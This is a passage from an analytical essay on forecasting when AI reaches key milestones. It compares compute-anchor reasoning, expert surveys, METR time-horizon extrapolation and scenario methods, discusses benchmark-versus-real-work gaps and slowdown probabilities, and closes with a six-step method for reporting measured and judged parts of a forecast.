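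*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this approach's record surprisingly good. But the approach's forecasts range from 2010 to 2050, mostly because forecasters disagreed about what to compare with the brain. Data on computing power can correct the trend in these forecasts, but not the estimate of how much computing power is enough.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, still prefers this kind of reasoning for tasks AI cannot yet do. A table of AI's important abilities from 2016 does not include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, so extrapolating from it would have missed most of the progress of the following decade. Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that language models could affect by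 the share that would be profitable to automate and by the expected savings, so his estimate leaves out any task AI learns to do later.

Erdil's alternative uses the brain as proof that a good enough learning algorithm exists. Finding one should take no more than about 10⁴⁵ computing operations, an upper limit based on how much useful computation evolution could have performed. AI developers have used at most about 10³⁰ so far. If every power of ten in between is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives a chance of

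$$\frac{3}{45-30} = 20\%$$

Erdil halves this to account for possible errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is higher because companies can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The calculation allows for a breakthrough that doesn't appear in any trend, but spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten is a judgement, like the starting assumption in Laplace's rule.

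Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often better for tasks AI can already do to some degree. It is therefore better suited to forecasting the time horizon on programming tasks than to forecasting when AI will outperform experts at all mental work. Erdil expects faster progress on tasks AI cannot yet do than extrapolation suggests. Tadepalli takes no firm position, but finds it plausible that progress outside AI research will be slower. Either possibility is a reason not to extend a trend in programming to everything else.

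Expert surveys don't use explicit models. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how it defined human-level AI. Answers also changed when the survey asked for the chance by a given year instead of the year for a given chance. An aggregate of prediction markets and forecasting sites gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030. Respondents may well have considered breaks, but we can't tell from a single date how much weight they gave them.

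| Forecast | Fitted to data | Judged | Left out | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* time-horizon model | METR's 80% time horizon | Shape of the curve, threshold | Limits on computing power for experiments | Superhuman coder: 2027 to 2028 |
| AI Futures model, December 2025 | Time horizons | Threshold, acceleration, research taste | Sudden new paradigms | Automated coder: 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) |
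| AI Futures update, November 2026 | Recent measurements from METR and Anthropic | How to extend each trend | Deliberate slowdowns | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Computing power, algorithms | Amount needed to match the brain | AI's effect on AI research | Transformative AI: 2050 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Nothing | Everything | Reasons for the answers | Human-level AI: 2047 or 2116 |

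### Benchmark hours and real work

Reaching 167 hours on METR's tasks may not mean that AI can do a month of real work. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses Google's and OpenAI's own data on real research work to estimate 80% time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's tasks are 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours).

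A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so at four months each, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. This holds only if the gap stays the same. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the lag, because OpenAI's time horizon in real work rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

Part of the gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers on the same fixes. If OpenAI measures tasks by the time its experienced staff would need, adjusting for this difference could reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Staff may also give better models harder tasks of the same nominal length, which would make progress in real work look slower than it is. Naam's comparison is still valuable because it uses work that somebody needed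 done.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania takes an earlier chart by Naam as a sign that rapid growth on benchmarks can mislead. *Where's my ten minute AGI* suggests this is because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most real tasks require knowledge of their surroundings. Requiring high reliability can also shorten a one-hour time horizon more than tenfold.

Marcus likewise points out that there are no results for success rates of 95% or 99%. The logistic curve behind the time horizon gives a rough idea of the difference, if the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon:

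| Required success rate | Task length when the 50% horizon is 167 hours | Extra wait until 167 hours at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33 hours | 9 months |
| 95% | 5.5 hours | 20 months |
| 99% | 48 minutes | 31 months |

These figures are uncertain because, as METR found, the curve's shape strongly affects estimates away from 50%. They show that the choice of milestone can change a forecast date more than a break in the trend can.

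The *AI 2027* forecasters expected a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones, and Naam credits them with saying so. Their newer method extrapolates the speed-up in coding, so it does not have to convert hours on a benchmark into real work. Instead, it relies on staff estimates of their own productivity, which may be too high.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about whether they allowed for a slowdown. Some of the forecasters assumed there would be none, while the accompanying material implied the opposite. A conditional forecast is useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, but predicting what will actually happen also requires estimating the chance of a slowdown, especially after companies paused some of their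 work in 2026.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown. Suppose also that a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, and would prevent four in five of those arrivals. If the two are independent, the overall chance is

$$0.5 \times (0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.2) = 40\%$$

The pace of progress and the chance of a slowdown are probably not independent, because rapid progress gives governments and companies more reason to intervene. If the chance of a slowdown is 40% in the fast futures and 10% in the slow ones, the average is still 25%, but the overall chance of arrival falls to 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 34%.

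The effect also depends on who slows down. A three-month pause at one company may not delay the industry's best score if a competitor is close behind. A complete stop by all leading companies would delay most milestones by about as long as it lasted, or less if researchers kept improving their methods.

A permanent halt needs separate treatment. If a forecast gives it a 12% chance, the chance of ever reaching the milestone is at most 88%, so the forecast has no 90th percentile date. Reporting the chance of a halt and the range of dates if there is no halt is clearer than giving a very late date.

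Efforts to control the pace of AI development could also change what the measurements mean. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published its base models' perplexity over time and suggested it as a metric for pacing AI development. If companies agreed to keep such a metric on a chosen path, its trend would mainly reflect their agreement. Forecasters would need other measures to estimate how fast AI could progress without it.

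### Scenarios without probabilities

Some organisations describe futures without assigning them probabilities. The OECD describes four trajectories for AI up to 2030, and the International AI Safety Report also uses scenarios. Knight's objection applies to a new paradigm or a government-ordered halt, because there is no good group of similar cases to count. A published figure of 15% may look as well supported as METR's scores even if it is only one person's guess. Omitting probabilities also lets people who disagree about the odds prepare for the same set of futures.

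Scenarios can be more specific than a probability distribution. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says a detailed story is worth working out even if that particular story is unlikely. Vague claims are more likely to be true but harder to learn from. But a vivid story can mislead readers about how likely it is, as when people treated a fast scenario as the forecast of *AI 2027*.

Bayesians reply that decisions imply weights anyway. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and prevents a loss of $100 million if progress is fast. An organisation that cares only about expected cost should pay for it if the chance of fast progress is above 10%. If it declines, it is acting as if the chance were no higher than that, even if it never writes down a number.

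However, a decision may not need a precise weight. In the working-month example, the chance of reaching 167 hours within a year is 19% without breaks and 28% with a 15% weight on each break. A precaution that is worthwhile when the chance is above 10% makes sense either way, but whether to take one that requires a chance above 25% depends on the weights. Scenarios are enough when the same choice is best across all plausible weights. Otherwise, forecasters have to state their disagreement about the weights openly.

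Thezvi applies similar reasoning to plans for AI. He argues that a plan should not require more time than 2027 allows, but should also still work if the crucial events come later. This is good advice where one plan can do both. But money and staff are limited, so organisations often have to favour one scenario over another.

### Reporting the two parts separately

A forecaster can keep the measured and judged parts of an estimate visible in six steps:

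1. Define the milestone on a single measure, and state whether the forecast assumes no slowdown.
2. Fit the trend and report the 80% range if it holds, with the data and starting point used. Point out any judgement already inside this range.
3. List each break scenario with its size, timing, weight and a short reason for that weight. Choose the weights before calculating the final date.
4. Combine the scenarios, and show the range for higher and lower weights as well.
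5. State what the calculation leaves out, such as the gap between a benchmark and real work.
6. Say in advance which results would change the weights.

A new estimate for the working-month milestone could start from the reported working week in September 2026. About 2.1 doublings would then remain, which would take just over eight months and put the milestone in May 2027.

| Part of the estimate | Entry |
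|---|---|
| Milestone | 50% time horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks |
| Condition | No deliberate slowdown |
| Trend | 40 hours in September 2026, doubling every four months |
| 80% range if the trend holds | February to August 2027 |
| Judgement inside that range | Slope error of 20%; METR's resampling implies about 10% |
| Break weights | 15% on a doubled slope and 15% on a halved slope, both from September |
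| 80% range with breaks | January to November 2027 |
| With weights of 5% each | January to September 2027 |
| With weights of 25% each | December 2026 to February 2028 |
| Left out | Gap between benchmark and real work, changes in METR's tasks |
| Expected time horizon in March 2027 | 113 hours on the old trend, 320 if the slope doubled, 67 if it halved |

A reader who disagrees with the 15% weights can replace them without refitting the trend. If the leading models reach about 300 hours in March 2027, the forecaster should give much more weight to a doubled slope. A result near 90 hours would fit either the old trend or a halved slope, so it should change the weights only slightly.
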